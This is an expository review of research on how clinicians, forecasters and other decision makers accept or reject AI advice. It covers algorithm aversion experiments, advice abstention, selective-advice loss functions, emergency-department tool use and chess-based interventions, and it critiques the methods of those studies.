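Rajpurkar and Topol describe three arrangements. In the first, the AI does preparatory work, such as gathering relevant facts from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In the stroke case, the AI might find that the patient takes blood thinners. In the second, the radiologist reads the scan first, and the AI turns her findings into a report with suggestions for follow-up. In the third, AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and they share the rest. Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model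 integration framework* that Rajpurkar and Topol favour the third arrangement. They thought AI would have to handle clinical context much better before the AI-first arrangement could spread widely.

These arrangements would prevent some disagreements. Software that only writes up the radiologist's findings offers no reading of the scan that could conflict with hers. But she would still have to check the report for accuracy, and a summary of the patient's records could leave out the blood thinners. Some systems that go first also interpret the image. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes software that drafts a complete chest X-ray report, which the radiologist pastes into the hospital's system and edits. She then has to judge the software's reading of the image, much as she would judge a flag.

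Dividing the cases also requires judging the software's reliability, because someone must decide which scans it can handle alone. But a hospital could make this decision once, using records of many patients, instead of having a radiologist make it many times a day.

The main harm is the loss of a second look. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* found no overlap between the brain bleeds that radiologists missed and those that AI missed. Together they could have caught them all, but only if the radiologists had accepted the software's correct flags. The chest X-ray research suggests that radiologists often give such advice too little weight.

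Rajpurkar has also suggested a more specific rule, in which AI reads the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure. This would spare clinicians a lot of checking. But suppose the software in the stroke case was only fairly sure about the bleed. The scan would go to the radiologist, and if she was confident that there was no bleed, she would never see the flag that might have changed her mind.

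The roles may not stay separate either. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* reports that Rajpurkar and Topol expect the boundaries between the arrangements to "often blur". Rajpurkar gives the example of a trauma centre where AI reads chest X-rays first overnight, but the doctor reads them first when teaching residents. That may suit each task, but a radiologist who works in both settings has to keep track of the software's current role. Radiology Business also notes that Rajpurkar co-founded a radiology AI company, so he has a commercial interest in how hospitals use such software.

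It is unclear who would be responsible if the software cleared a scan without a radiologist reviewing it and missed a bleed. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey by the European Society of Radiology in which 41 percent of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving an AI system, and another 41 percent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Both answers make the radiologist at least partly responsible, which would be hard to defend to a radiologist who had never seen the scan.

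Rajpurkar and Topol called for hospitals to test their arrangements in pilot programmes. The Swedish breast-screening trial by Hernström and colleagues tested something close to one way of dividing cases, and its results are good evidence for letting software direct radiologists' attention. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial did not test whether software can safely clear cases alone. Its count of readings also can't show whether the radiologists were less confused about the software's role.

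## From burden to rejection of advice

Someone who has to keep judging recommendations without being sure what they are for may eventually reject them. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that the accumulated effort is part of the reason. This claim is hard to test, partly because researchers have used the term "algorithm aversion" for several different behaviours.

### Three behaviours under one name

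People can discount advice, considering it but giving it less weight than it deserves. They can refuse to use a system after seeing it make mistakes. They can also stop consulting it, so they never learn what it would have advised.

| Behaviour | Example | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Discounting advice** | A dermatologist puts the chance of cancer at 30 percent, sees the software's 80 percent, and settles on 35 | The weight on advice (here 0.1), or how often people switch to the recommended option |
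| **Refusing after errors** | A forecaster sees a model miss badly and bets on her own forecasts instead | Whether people choose the model less often once they have seen its record |
| **No longer consulting** | An emergency physician stops opening a program | How often people open it |

Burden could contribute to all of these, but in different ways. The dermatologist has already read the software's rating and compared it with her own, so she saves little effort by discounting it. The physician who never opens the program avoids nearly all the work. People can refuse a system for its errors only if they find out about them, and doctors and loan officers often don't.

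Rejecting advice is not aversion if the advice would not have improved the decision. For example, a physician who stops opening a program that only tells her what she already knows is saving time.

### Early experiments with opposite results

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) examined whether people refuse to use a model after seeing it make errors. In the first of its five studies, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well real students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants first saw the model's predictions for 15 students next to the true results. Others saw how their own predictions had turned out, or both sets, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would count for ten more students, and earned a dollar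 for each counted prediction that came close.

The model was more accurate than people in all five studies. Yet participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in a model faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. They compared this to a driver who still trusts her own judgment after choosing a bad route but stops trusting her GPS after it makes a similar mistake.

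In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference when they studied how much weight people give to advice. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), and guessed again. Participants who thought the estimate came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for those who thought it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged other people's guesses.

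These results are compatible. The people who guessed weights had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 studies who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than the human. Later papers have still cited the 2015 work as evidence that people generally distrust algorithms.

Even a weight of 0.45 on the algorithm's advice was too low. Someone who gets advice from one randomly chosen person should usually weight it equally with their own estimate, and this advice was the average of hundreds of guesses, so it deserved more. The participants discounted the algorithm's advice but preferred it to advice from people. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who regularly make forecasts relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, and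 were less accurate as a result.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. The paper also describes a survey of 240 firms by Sanders and Manrodt. Many of the firms did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer forecasting errors. The firms that used algorithms may have been better at forecasting for other reasons too.

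### What physicians do with the advice

Physicians may say they dislike AI advice and still follow it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with advice written by human experts, but half the participants thought the advice came from an AI system and the other half thought it came from an experienced radiologist. The advice was wrong in two cases.

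The radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, while the other physicians' ratings showed no clear difference. But the supposed source had no clear effect on either group's diagnoses, and both groups did much worse when the advice was wrong. About 28 percent of the radiologists and 42 percent of the other physicians misdiagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice. The radiologists' ratings alone would suggest algorithm aversion, but they often followed bad advice whatever its supposed source.

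This is good evidence that physicians do not generally refuse to follow AI. It is weaker evidence about burden, because eight cases in a single session leave little time for effort to build up. The physicians also saw the advice together with the X-ray, so they had no earlier diagnosis of their own to defend.

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists, who had about 15 years of experience on average, to rate 24 pictures of skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant before seeing an AI's rating. The dermatologists could then change their own ratings. They knew that the AI was right about 80 percent of the time.

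The dermatologists were right 63 percent of the time on their own and improved by only about one percentage point with the AI. Following its advice every time would have raised their accuracy to 79 percent. In 1,384 cases, the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the dermatologist ended up with the right answer in 139 of them, or 10 percent. Küper and colleagues counted ratings near the middle of the scale as wrong, so some of those first answers expressed doubt rather than a firm mistake, which makes it more surprising that the advice had so little effect.

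More experienced dermatologists trusted and relied on the AI slightly less. But those with more than five years of experience gained about as much accuracy as those with fewer.

The dermatologists clearly discounted good advice. On average they moved about 10 percent of the way towards it, whereas people usually move 30 to 35 percent of the way towards advice, according to Logg and colleagues. It is less clear whether the dermatologists discounted the advice because it came from a machine, since nobody in the study got the same advice from a colleague. The study also didn't measure burden, so it can't show whether effort contributed to the discounting.

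### The abstention experiment

Wolczynski and colleagues measured burden in an experiment on abstention, where a system withholds its advice on some cases. They recruited 600 people in the United States online and kept the 455 who passed attention and comprehension checks. Each participant made eight financial decisions, such as how to invest $5,000 for three to five years. Each question had four or five options, two of which were good. For the $5,000 question, the good options were a low-fee stock index fund and a mix of mostly stock and bond funds. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response, and then kept or changed their choice. They never found out whether their answers were right.

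The AI recommended only good options. One group got advice on all eight decisions. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its advice would be highly valuable, and on two of the decisions the AI displayed "No advice available." The researchers had picked those two at random, so the remaining advice was no better than the first group's. On the last two decisions, everyone got advice, always for a good option they had not chosen. The researchers counted how often people switched to it.

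The researchers expected abstention to help mainly people who considered themselves knowledgeable, because these people must reconcile each recommendation with their own confident judgement. They therefore compared the 115 participants who rated their financial skill highest with the other 340. After the last decision, participants rated their burden on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Advice on all eight decisions | Advice withheld on two |
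|---|---|---|
| **Self-rated experts: advice accepted** | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| **Others: advice accepted** | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| **Self-rated experts: burden** | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| **Others: burden** | 2.81 | 2.81 |

Abstention reduced the burden on self-rated experts and made them more willing to accept later advice. It did not reduce the burden on those who did not rate themselves as experts. They accepted slightly less advice, though chance could explain that drop.

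The self-rated experts were not professionals and were not much better at the task than the other participants, but their confidence kept them from benefiting as much from sound advice. In the group with constant advice, they got 65 percent of the last two decisions right before seeing the advice, compared with 61 percent for everyone else. After seeing it, they got 78 percent right, compared with 90 percent for everyone else.

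Experts who received constant advice also seem to have become less receptive to it. When their first answer was wrong, they accepted 56.7 percent of recommendations before the two groups' treatment first differed and 41.4 percent afterwards. In the group with abstention, the same measure rose from 60.6 to 67.2 percent. Abstention may therefore have prevented a decline rather than made experts more receptive. The decline is uncertain because it is based on few observations and could be due to chance. The 25.8-point gap between the groups afterwards is stronger evidence.

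A higher acceptance rate is not always an improvement. About two thirds of the experts' first answers on the last two decisions were already good, so experts who refused the advice in those cases lost nothing, because accepting it would only have replaced one good option with another. Abstention seemed to increase acceptance more when the first answer was wrong, but that result was borderline. The experts with abstention also gave more correct final answers (87 percent compared with 78), though more of their first answers had been correct too (71 percent compared with 65).

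### Whether burden explains the difference

In the experiment, self-rated experts who got less advice reported less burden and accepted more of the advice that followed. Wolczynski and colleagues used mediation analysis to find out whether the lower burden caused the higher acceptance. This method splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate factor, here burden, and the part that doesn't.

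Abstention lowered the experts' burden by half a point. Across all participants, each extra point of burden was associated with about 20 percent lower odds of acceptance, so a half-point drop should raise the odds by about 12 percent. But acceptance rose from 38.2 to 53.3 percent, which is an increase in the odds of about 85 percent. The researchers estimated that lower burden accounted for 2.3 percentage points of this rise, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 6.2. That is about 15 percent of the total difference of 15.1 points.

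The paper nevertheless concludes that burden accounts for the effect, partly because the remaining effect of abstention was close to zero once the analysis included burden. But the analysis estimated a single remaining effect for experts and non-experts together. Abstention raised acceptance among experts and seemed to lower it among non-experts, so the two effects could cancel out. A combined estimate near zero therefore doesn't show that burden explains the rise among experts.

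Another weakness is that participants completed the burden questionnaire only after the last decision, partly by rating whether it was difficult to judge when to rely on the AI. Rejecting two recommendations might have led an expert to remember the whole session as harder work and so report a higher burden. Wolczynski and colleagues accept that their evidence is consistent with their explanation but does not prove it.

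Burden also can't explain why the experts accepted less advice in the first place. Under constant advice, the others reported slightly more burden but accepted nearly twice as much. Saving time doesn't fully explain the experts' relief either. In the part of the experiment where the AI withheld advice, both groups spent about 20 seconds less per decision after seeing its response, but only the experts reported less burden. Perhaps having to defend their own answer wears confident people out, but that would be hard to tell apart from annoyance.

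The two groups differed in how often the advice contradicted their choices, as well as in how much advice they got. When the abstention group got no advice, the constant-advice group got a recommendation to switch to the second good option, even if the participant had already picked a good one. Participants with constant advice therefore met about three disagreements in the first six decisions, compared with about one in the abstention group. A confident person who has chosen an index fund and is then told to switch to something equally good may reasonably decide that the advice isn't worth much.

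Wolczynski and colleagues tested this on the 55 experts who got constant advice. Those who had faced more disagreements with the advice accepted about as much of it at the end as those who had faced fewer, whose acceptance fell further. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because all 55 got the two extra recommendations to switch, and any further disagreements came from participants' wrong first answers. The test therefore compares people who made more mistakes with people who made fewer, and can't show how they would have behaved without the extra recommendations. A comparison group in which the two extra recommendations agreed with good answers would settle the question.

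The other checks are more reassuring:

- People's actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to abstention, so what mattered was how skilled they thought they were.
- Abstention did not raise the experts' confidence in the AI, as it might have if rarer advice seemed more valuable.
- It did not change their confidence in their own answers either.
- The favourable description of selective advice had no visible effect by itself, since the experts in both groups accepted advice at similar rates until the AI first withheld some.

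The last check is based on few decisions, so it could have missed a moderate effect. It is also possible that the description began to matter once people saw the AI hold back. The experiment is fairly good evidence that confident people stay more receptive when they get less advice of this kind. It is much weaker evidence that burden is the reason, and it covers only a 15-minute session with no real money at stake.

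### Physicians who stopped opening the software

A four-week trial in an emergency department provides evidence from professionals over a longer period. It tested SHAKED, a system built on several language models that gives emergency physicians suggestions about their patients. One emergency unit had access to SHAKED while a parallel unit worked as usual, and the trial covered 1,138 patients. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results, which appeared in *Nature Medicine*.

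Physicians' use of the software fell from 68 to 30 percent over the four weeks. Bad advice is unlikely to explain the decline, because reviewers had judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate and the researchers found no harm to patients. The odds that a physician would open the software also fell by 28 percent with each additional hour on shift.

A 28 percent cut in the odds each hour compounds quickly. Suppose a physician has a 60 percent chance (odds of 1.5) of opening the software for a patient at the start of a shift. That chance would fall to about 29 percent (odds of 0.4) after four hours and about 10 percent after eight.

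Yesil writes that fatigue during shifts drove the decline, but this treats two separate findings as one. Fatigue may explain why physicians used SHAKED less at the end of a shift than at the start. It doesn't explain why they used it less in the fourth week than in the first, unless their shifts grew longer or they became more tired each week. The novelty may have worn off, or the physicians may have learned what SHAKED tended to suggest. Even the decline within shifts may have another cause, since physicians near the end of a shift may be finishing work on patients they have already assessed and so have fewer questions to ask.

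It is also unclear which effort the physicians were avoiding. They had to open SHAKED before they could judge its advice, and Yesil's figures show how often they opened it, not how often they accepted what they read. A busy physician may skip the program because it takes her away from the screen she is working on, or because she remembers that its suggestions take several minutes to check. Researchers could test these explanations by displaying the suggestions automatically on some shifts. If physicians still acted on them less as the hours passed, the effort of opening the program could not be the whole explanation.

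The effort of using a system can matter a great deal even when there is little advice to judge. The 2026 review *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* describes a project by Greenbaum and colleagues that reduced the typing needed to record a patient's main complaint from 11.6 keystrokes to 0.6. The share of complaints that staff recorded in a standard form rose from 26 to 97 percent. In the abstention experiment, by contrast, the experts received advice without requesting it, so the effort of opening a program can't explain why they rejected it.

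Physicians don't always abandon such tools within a month. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* reports on a pilot with 28 senior physicians in nine specialties. Eighteen used the system daily over 30 days, and five gave up after trying it. Use remained high even though the icon for opening the program was missing for some patients in the first week. But for most of the pilot, the system only searched hospital documents. A physician who asks for an old test result has already decided that she needs it, and she doesn't have to weigh it against her own diagnosis.

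The SHAKED physicians seem to have been selective too. The odds that they would use the software were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which looks more like saving effort for cases where help was worth having than like rejecting the software. They may also have been right to use it less, since an appropriate output can still suggest only what the physician was about to do. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, and chance could explain the slightly shorter consultations in the unit with SHAKED. But because use had fallen to 30 percent, the trial had little chance of showing what the software could do for physicians who kept using it.

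### Other reasons to turn advice down

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists several causes of aversion that researchers have proposed, including a low tolerance for errors, tasks that seem subjective, ethical concerns about high-risk decisions, and algorithms that are hard to understand. The burden of judging the advice is an alternative explanation, though more than one may apply to the same person.

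Errors in the advice are the best-established cause of rejection, but they can't explain every case, because participants in the abstention experiment got only sound advice and no feedback. Some of the self-rated experts may still have believed they were seeing errors, since someone who is sure of a wrong answer will take a correct recommendation for a mistake.

Overconfidence fits much of the evidence. Logg and colleagues ask whether people who ignore an algorithm trust it too little or trust themselves too much. On the last two decisions with constant advice, self-rated experts' confidence in their first answers averaged 70 out of 100, compared with 47 for everyone else, though the experts were right only slightly more often. This overconfidence probably explains much of the difference between the two groups' acceptance rates. It doesn't explain the effect of abstention, because the experts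 were equally confident with and without abstention.

A wish to stay in control could explain that effect. Abstention left two decisions entirely to the participant, and the questionnaire had no questions about control. People also accept an algorithm more readily when they can adjust its forecasts, which is consistent with a wish for control. This finding is harder to explain by burden, since deciding on an adjustment is extra work. But people may like adjustments because they expect to correct the algorithm's mistakes, not because they value control for its own sake.

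Alert fatigue, in which clinicians respond to fewer of a system's warnings as the number of warnings grows, is closest to the burden explanation. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Ancker and colleagues as evidence that large numbers of recommendations substantially reduce acceptance. People may run out of attention, or they may learn that most alerts don't matter. For example, most of the patients whom the first Epic sepsis model flagged at the University of Michigan did not have sepsis, so a doctor who begins to ignore such alerts may be judging them accurately.

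These two reasons need different tests. Removing half of all alerts at random would let doctors give each remaining alert more attention without changing the share of false alarms. If doctors then responded to a larger share of the alerts, the number of alerts must have been part of the problem. The abstention experiment came close to this test by withholding sound advice at random, which is its main advantage over field studies of alerts.

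People may also reject advice because of what they would have to do next. *Aligning incentives*, a commentary by Li, Navathe and Zhang (2025), describes an obstetrician whose software flags a patient as at risk of depression during or after pregnancy. Judging the alert may take her a minute. If she accepts it, she has to spend time, often unpaid, finding help for the patient, and little may be available. If she reads it and does nothing, she may worry about a lawsuit. The commentary offers no data on how often such concerns lead doctors to ignore alerts, but making this alert easier to judge would not help the obstetrician find care for her patient. Li and colleagues suggest building referral information into the software and letting clinicians bill for the extra time.

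## Reducing the number of judgements people must make

The abstention experiment withheld some of its advice at random. A more useful system would withhold the advice least likely to help, so that people would have fewer recommendations to judge and lose little. Other designs replace the recommendation with facts or a short list of options, or settle questions about the system before anyone has a case to decide.

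### When advice is worth the interruption

Advice is worth giving only if the expected improvement in the decision exceeds the cost of the person's attention. In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski and colleagues turn this into a loss function, a formula for what a piece of advice can be expected to cost. It applies when an expert has already answered a yes-or-no question:

L = p(a) × V(y, ŷ) + (1 − p(a)) × V(y, h) + α × I(ŷ ≠ h)

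- y is the correct answer, h is the expert's first judgement and ŷ is the system's advice.
- V is the loss from a final decision, given the correct answer. It is zero if the decision is right.
- p(a) is the estimated chance that the expert will accept advice that contradicts the first judgement.
- α is the cost of reconciling the advice with that judgement.
- I(ŷ ≠ h) is 1 if the two conflict and 0 if they agree, so agreement costs nothing.

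If the system gives no advice, the first judgement stands and the loss is V(y, h). Nobody knows the correct answer yet, so the system averages the loss over both possible answers, weighted by its estimate of how likely each is. It gives the advice only if the average loss is lower with it than without it.

Suppose a loan officer is about to approve an application, and the software correctly estimates a 60 percent chance that refusing is right. A wrong decision either way is a loss of 100 units, and the effort of working through the disagreement is a loss of 10. Her expected loss from a wrong decision is 60 if she approves and 40 if she refuses, so accepting the advice reduces it by 20.

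| | 40% chance that she accepts | 70% chance that she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected gain from a better decision** | 0.4 × 20 = 8 | 0.7 × 20 = 14 |
| **Cost of reconciling** | 10 | 10 |
| **Net effect of advising** | −2 | +4 |
| **What the system does** | Stays silent | Advises |

The advice is equally good in both columns, but it is worth giving only if she is more likely than not to accept it. If her chance of accepting were below 10 percent, the software would not show the advice even when it calculated a 100 percent chance that she was wrong, so people who rarely accept advice would get none under this rule.

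The rule can also favour advice that is probably wrong. Suppose a doctor sees no sign of heart disease, and the software puts the chance of disease at 40 percent. If missing the disease counts as a loss of 300 and a false alarm as a loss of 100, the expected loss is 120 for her judgement and 60 for the advice.

### Tests on simulated experts

Wolczynski and colleagues built a program that follows this rule and tested it on data about heart disease, loan applications and staff turnover. They used simulated experts, who made certain kinds of mistakes and accepted advice depending on their own confidence and the program's.

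A program that advised on every case worsened the simulated expert's results the most, sometimes even when it was more accurate than the expert. A selective program, which advised only on some cases, either improved the expert's results or left them no worse. In one simulation, the expert diagnosed 90 percent of men correctly but only 60 percent of women, and was very confident about both. Most of the patients were men, but 65 percent of the selective program's advice concerned women.

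Another simulation counted a missed case of heart disease as three times as bad as a false alarm. When the selective program contradicted the expert, it was right 35 percent of the time. The expert ended up making about 18 percent more mistakes overall, but the total loss still fell because the program reversed 70 percent of the expert's missed cases.

The program also displayed an average confidence of about 87 percent when it contradicted the expert. This score measured how often its rules were right across all the cases they covered, including easy ones where the expert would have agreed, so it greatly overstated the program's reliability when the two disagreed. The simulated expert kept accepting the advice, but a real expert who discovered that two out of three contradictions were wrong might stop listening, unless someone had explained that the program was meant to err on the side of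 caution.

These simulations show that the rule works if people behave roughly as the researchers assumed. When the researchers made the program's estimates of acceptance less accurate, its benefit shrank, though it still mostly avoided doing harm.

### An experiment on when to advise

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested selective advice on 1,096 online participants. Each participant read descriptions of 50 real criminal defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant, once released before trial, would commit another crime or fail to appear in court. An algorithm estimated the same chance from the same kind of description.

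For one group, a second program decided whether to show the algorithm's estimate. Noti and Chen had trained it on 6,250 predictions from an earlier experiment to recognise when the algorithm was likely to be closer to the truth than the person. It used the case, the algorithm's estimate and the participant's first answer, and showed the advice in 37 percent of cases. Other groups got advice on every case, on randomly chosen cases, or not at all. A final group got advice in exactly the cases where the algorithm was closer than the participant, which requires already knowing the outcome.

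The score in the table is 1 minus the squared error. If someone gives a defendant a 30 percent chance of breaking the terms and the defendant then breaks them, the error is 0.7 and the score is 0.51. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

| Advice shown | Average score | Advice adopted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| **Never** | 0.719 | – |
| **On random cases** | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| **On every case** | 0.770 | 30.5% |
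| **When the trained program chose** | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| **Exactly when the algorithm was closer** | 0.825 | 72.3% |

Selective advice led to slightly better predictions than constant advice. About a third of the defendants broke their terms, so anyone who answered 30 percent every time would have scored about 0.78, the same as the group with selective advice. The higher score in the last row suggests that better timing of advice could improve predictions much more.

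The selective program also changed the kind of mistakes people made. If estimates above 30 percent count as high risk, participants wrongly rated 23 percent of the defendants who kept to their terms as high risk, compared with 38 percent under constant advice. But they rated 51 percent of those who broke their terms as low risk, compared with 42 percent under constant advice.

The training method may explain this shift. Most defendants kept to their terms, and for them the lower of two estimates is always closer to the truth, so the program may have learned to show the algorithm's estimate mainly when it was lower than the participant's. A court that worried more about new crimes than about needless detention might prefer the constant advice. The loss function allows the two errors to be weighted differently, which could correct the shift.

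People who received advice at random times adopted it more than twice as often as people who received it constantly, even though random timing did not select better advice. Within the random group, people who happened to receive less advice also responded to it more strongly. This fits the greater acceptance among self-rated experts in the abstention experiment. But the random group's predictions were slightly worse than those of the group with constant advice, so higher acceptance did not make up for the advice they missed.

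Constant advice also led people to imitate the algorithm. The algorithm never estimated anyone's risk as zero, and participants who saw every estimate almost never did either. People without advice answered zero 10.5 percent of the time, and these answers were more accurate than their average answer. Participants with selective advice answered zero 11 percent of the time.

These were online workers rather than judges, and judges might respond differently to both the advice and the silence.

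### What people have to make of silence

When a system withholds advice, people have to work out what that means. The trained program was right about whether to show advice in 74 percent of cases. Given how often it showed advice and how often the algorithm's estimate was closer than the participant's, this implies that the algorithm had the better estimate in about one in five of the cases where the program withheld advice. It also implies that about one in three of the recommendations shown were no better than the participant's own estimate.

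Silence is even harder to interpret if it depends on whether the person is likely to accept advice. In the loan example, the software estimates that the officer is probably wrong, but stays silent because she has a 40 percent chance of accepting its advice. If she takes the silence as agreement, she will become more confident in a bad decision. A colleague who made the same judgement about the same applicant, but was more likely to accept advice, would get a warning. If the loan then failed, the bank would have to explain why its software had warned only one of them.

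Some people also want advice. In the abstention experiment, withholding the system's advice did not make people who didn't rate themselves as experts feel less burdened. A button that reveals the advice would help them, but people who are confidently wrong would rarely press it.

The rule also needs a good estimate of each person's weaknesses. Wolczynski and colleagues propose that experts first work through practice cases, recording their answers, their confidence and whether they accept advice from an ordinary system. This takes time and may produce too few results to be useful. If a doctor correctly judges 60 percent of women with suspected heart disease, her score on 20 practice cases could easily fall anywhere from 40 to 80 percent. The program may also need her answer and her confidence on each real case before it can decide whether to advise, and the formula doesn't count the effort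 of supplying them.

A simpler policy is to withhold advice whenever the system is unsure, which requires no model of the person. The chest X-ray research, also covered in an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, supports this policy because the AI's uncertain predictions did harm. The policy is easier to explain to users, but they still receive confident advice on cases they would have got right anyway.

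### A shorter list of options

A system can also narrow down the options and let the person choose among those that remain. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, with 1,600 people playing a game about containing a wildfire. At each step, the system blocked some of the burning patches by greying them out, and participants chose which of the rest to deal with.

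An AI agent scored every option from 0 to 1, and the system kept those within a set margin of the best score. If four options score 1, 0.95, 0.6 and 0, a margin of 0.1 leaves the first two. A margin of 0 normally leaves only the AI's favourite, and a margin of 1 leaves the person free to choose anything. The researchers found the best margin by trying many of them on players. (They also added small random boosts to the scores, which helped with the search.)

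People with the narrowed list did about 30 percent better than people playing alone and over 2 percent better than the AI agent by itself. Beating the agent is unusual, because people advised by a stronger system often do worse than the system alone. Players didn't have to decide when to trust the AI, since they could not overrule it.

The same restriction would be a serious problem in a hospital or a child-welfare office. If the system removes the right option because it lacks a fact the person knows, the person can't choose that option. Letting people choose options outside the list would solve this, but they would again have to judge whether the system was right to exclude an option. The method therefore suits decisions where the system rarely leaves out the best option and people are good at choosing among the few that remain.

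### Facts instead of a recommendation

People have no recommendation to accept or reject if the system only gathers and organises the facts. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tried this in emergency care for injured children, where doctors hear a stream of spoken findings and must decide within minutes. They showed 12 simulated cases to 35 clinicians from six American health systems. The clinicians had about two minutes per case to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

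In some cases, the clinicians only heard the report and saw a monitor with the vital signs. In others, a display also collected the findings as they came in and highlighted abnormal or worsening values. In the rest, the display also gave a recommendation at the end of the report, and this recommendation was right 75 percent of the time. The researchers chose many borderline cases, and clinicians without the display got only about 56 percent of the decisions right.

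The odds of a right decision were 1.8 times as high when a display gave facts and a recommendation as when there was no display. They were 1.26 times as high when the display gave only the facts, but chance could explain that difference. Chance could also explain the difference between the two displays, so the study doesn't show that adding a recommendation is better than giving the facts alone.

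Some of the recommendation's apparent benefit was probably due to chance or to differences between the cases. Clinicians settled many of their answers before the recommendation appeared, and these early answers were right 64 percent of the time in the cases that would end with a recommendation and 55 percent of the time in the cases with facts only, although the displays were identical up to that point. Clinicians corrected a few early mistakes after seeing the recommendation, which would remove those mistakes from the early answers and raise the accuracy of the rest. But they switched from a wrong answer to a right one only 15 times after a correct recommendation, and kept a wrong answer 51 times.

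Neither display slowed the clinicians down, though the spoken report largely determined their pace. Twelve said they had ignored the recommendations. Others valued a conflicting recommendation because it made them stop and think, as cognitive forcing is meant to do. The clinicians had fewer worries about the display of facts, but a few pointed out that it could emphasise the wrong finding or leave one out. A summary is easier to accept than a recommendation partly because it looks neutral, so people may check it less.

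A study of pilots who had to divert a flight offers some support from outside medicine (Zhang and others, cited by Reicherts and colleagues). Pilots accepted a system that highlighted problems at nearby airports more readily than one that recommended an airport, and they were less likely to make a mistake by following it. They decided faster when the two were combined. A display can help a great deal with the pilots' main difficulty, which was bringing together data from several sources rather than interpreting it. It would have helped the bone-age radiologists at Urbanside less, because they already had the X-ray and the textbook in front of them.

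### The moves after a recommended move

Many decisions come in sequences, so advice on one can affect the next. In *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration* (2025), Poulidis, Ge and colleagues studied this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. At critical moments in some games, a chess program showed them the best move. In other games, it only told them that the moment was critical. They also played games without help.

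Players who saw the best move played better on that move, but they made more mistakes and took longer on the following moves, when they had no help. Players who received only an alert improved less at first but also played better afterwards. Both kinds of help led to better overall results than no help, so the later mistakes only partly offset the benefit of seeing the best move.

Strong players got more than 70 percent of the benefit of a recommended move from just an alert that the position was critical. Weaker players got less, presumably because knowing that a position is critical doesn't help someone who can't find the right move. An alert thus spares experts from judging a recommendation, but novices may need the recommendation.

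Poulidis and colleagues think that the recommended moves interrupted players' thinking and reduced their effort. Another explanation is that the best move led to positions the players did not understand. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues studied this problem in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026). A chess engine picks the move that is best if play afterwards is perfect. A weaker player may do better with a move that is objectively worse but easier to follow up.

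Researchers trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict how players at each level would move and how their games would end. Then 20 club players played 600 games that started just after a move by a typical human, a move by the engine Stockfish, or the move that the model predicted to be best for someone at their level. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the model's move than after Stockfish's. Stronger players did about equally well after either.

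The researchers had picked positions where they expected the model's choice to improve results by at least 20 percentage points. In simulations on ordinary positions, its advantage over Stockfish was only about 2 points for weak players and 0.3 for strong ones. Even with 256 million recorded decisions with known outcomes, far more than most professions have, the model misjudged people. The expected advantage did not appear among the strongest players and exceeded 35 points among the weakest.

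In further simulations, Stockfish's moves became the better choice once the program intervened often enough to follow up on its earlier moves. It is therefore more important for a system that advises only occasionally to account for what the person will do alone. For example, a hospital program might recommend a treatment that works best with daily blood tests, but a clinic that can test only once a month would do better with a simpler drug. A doctor who is advised to use the simpler drug needs to know that it is the best choice for her clinic and not the best treatment in general, so that she can judge whether it suits a patient who could be tested every day elsewhere.

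### Work done before the decision

Many questions about a system have the same answer for every case, so an organisation can settle them once. A hospital needs records of roughly 100 patients with sepsis to estimate, within about 10 percentage points, what share of septic patients its alert catches. If 7 percent of patients develop sepsis, the hospital needs records of about 1,400 stays. A doctor who sees ten septic patients a year would need ten years to learn as much. Local testing is especially valuable for a product like the current Epic sepsis model, which needs very different alert settings in Michigan and Atlanta.

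Wolczynski and colleagues suggest testing each advisor on practice cases with the expert who will use it, and not using it if it doesn't improve the expert's decisions. In their simulations, this extra check made the advice slightly safer. Running it for every doctor in a hospital would be expensive, but a department could at least check whether its doctors as a group do better with a system than without it.

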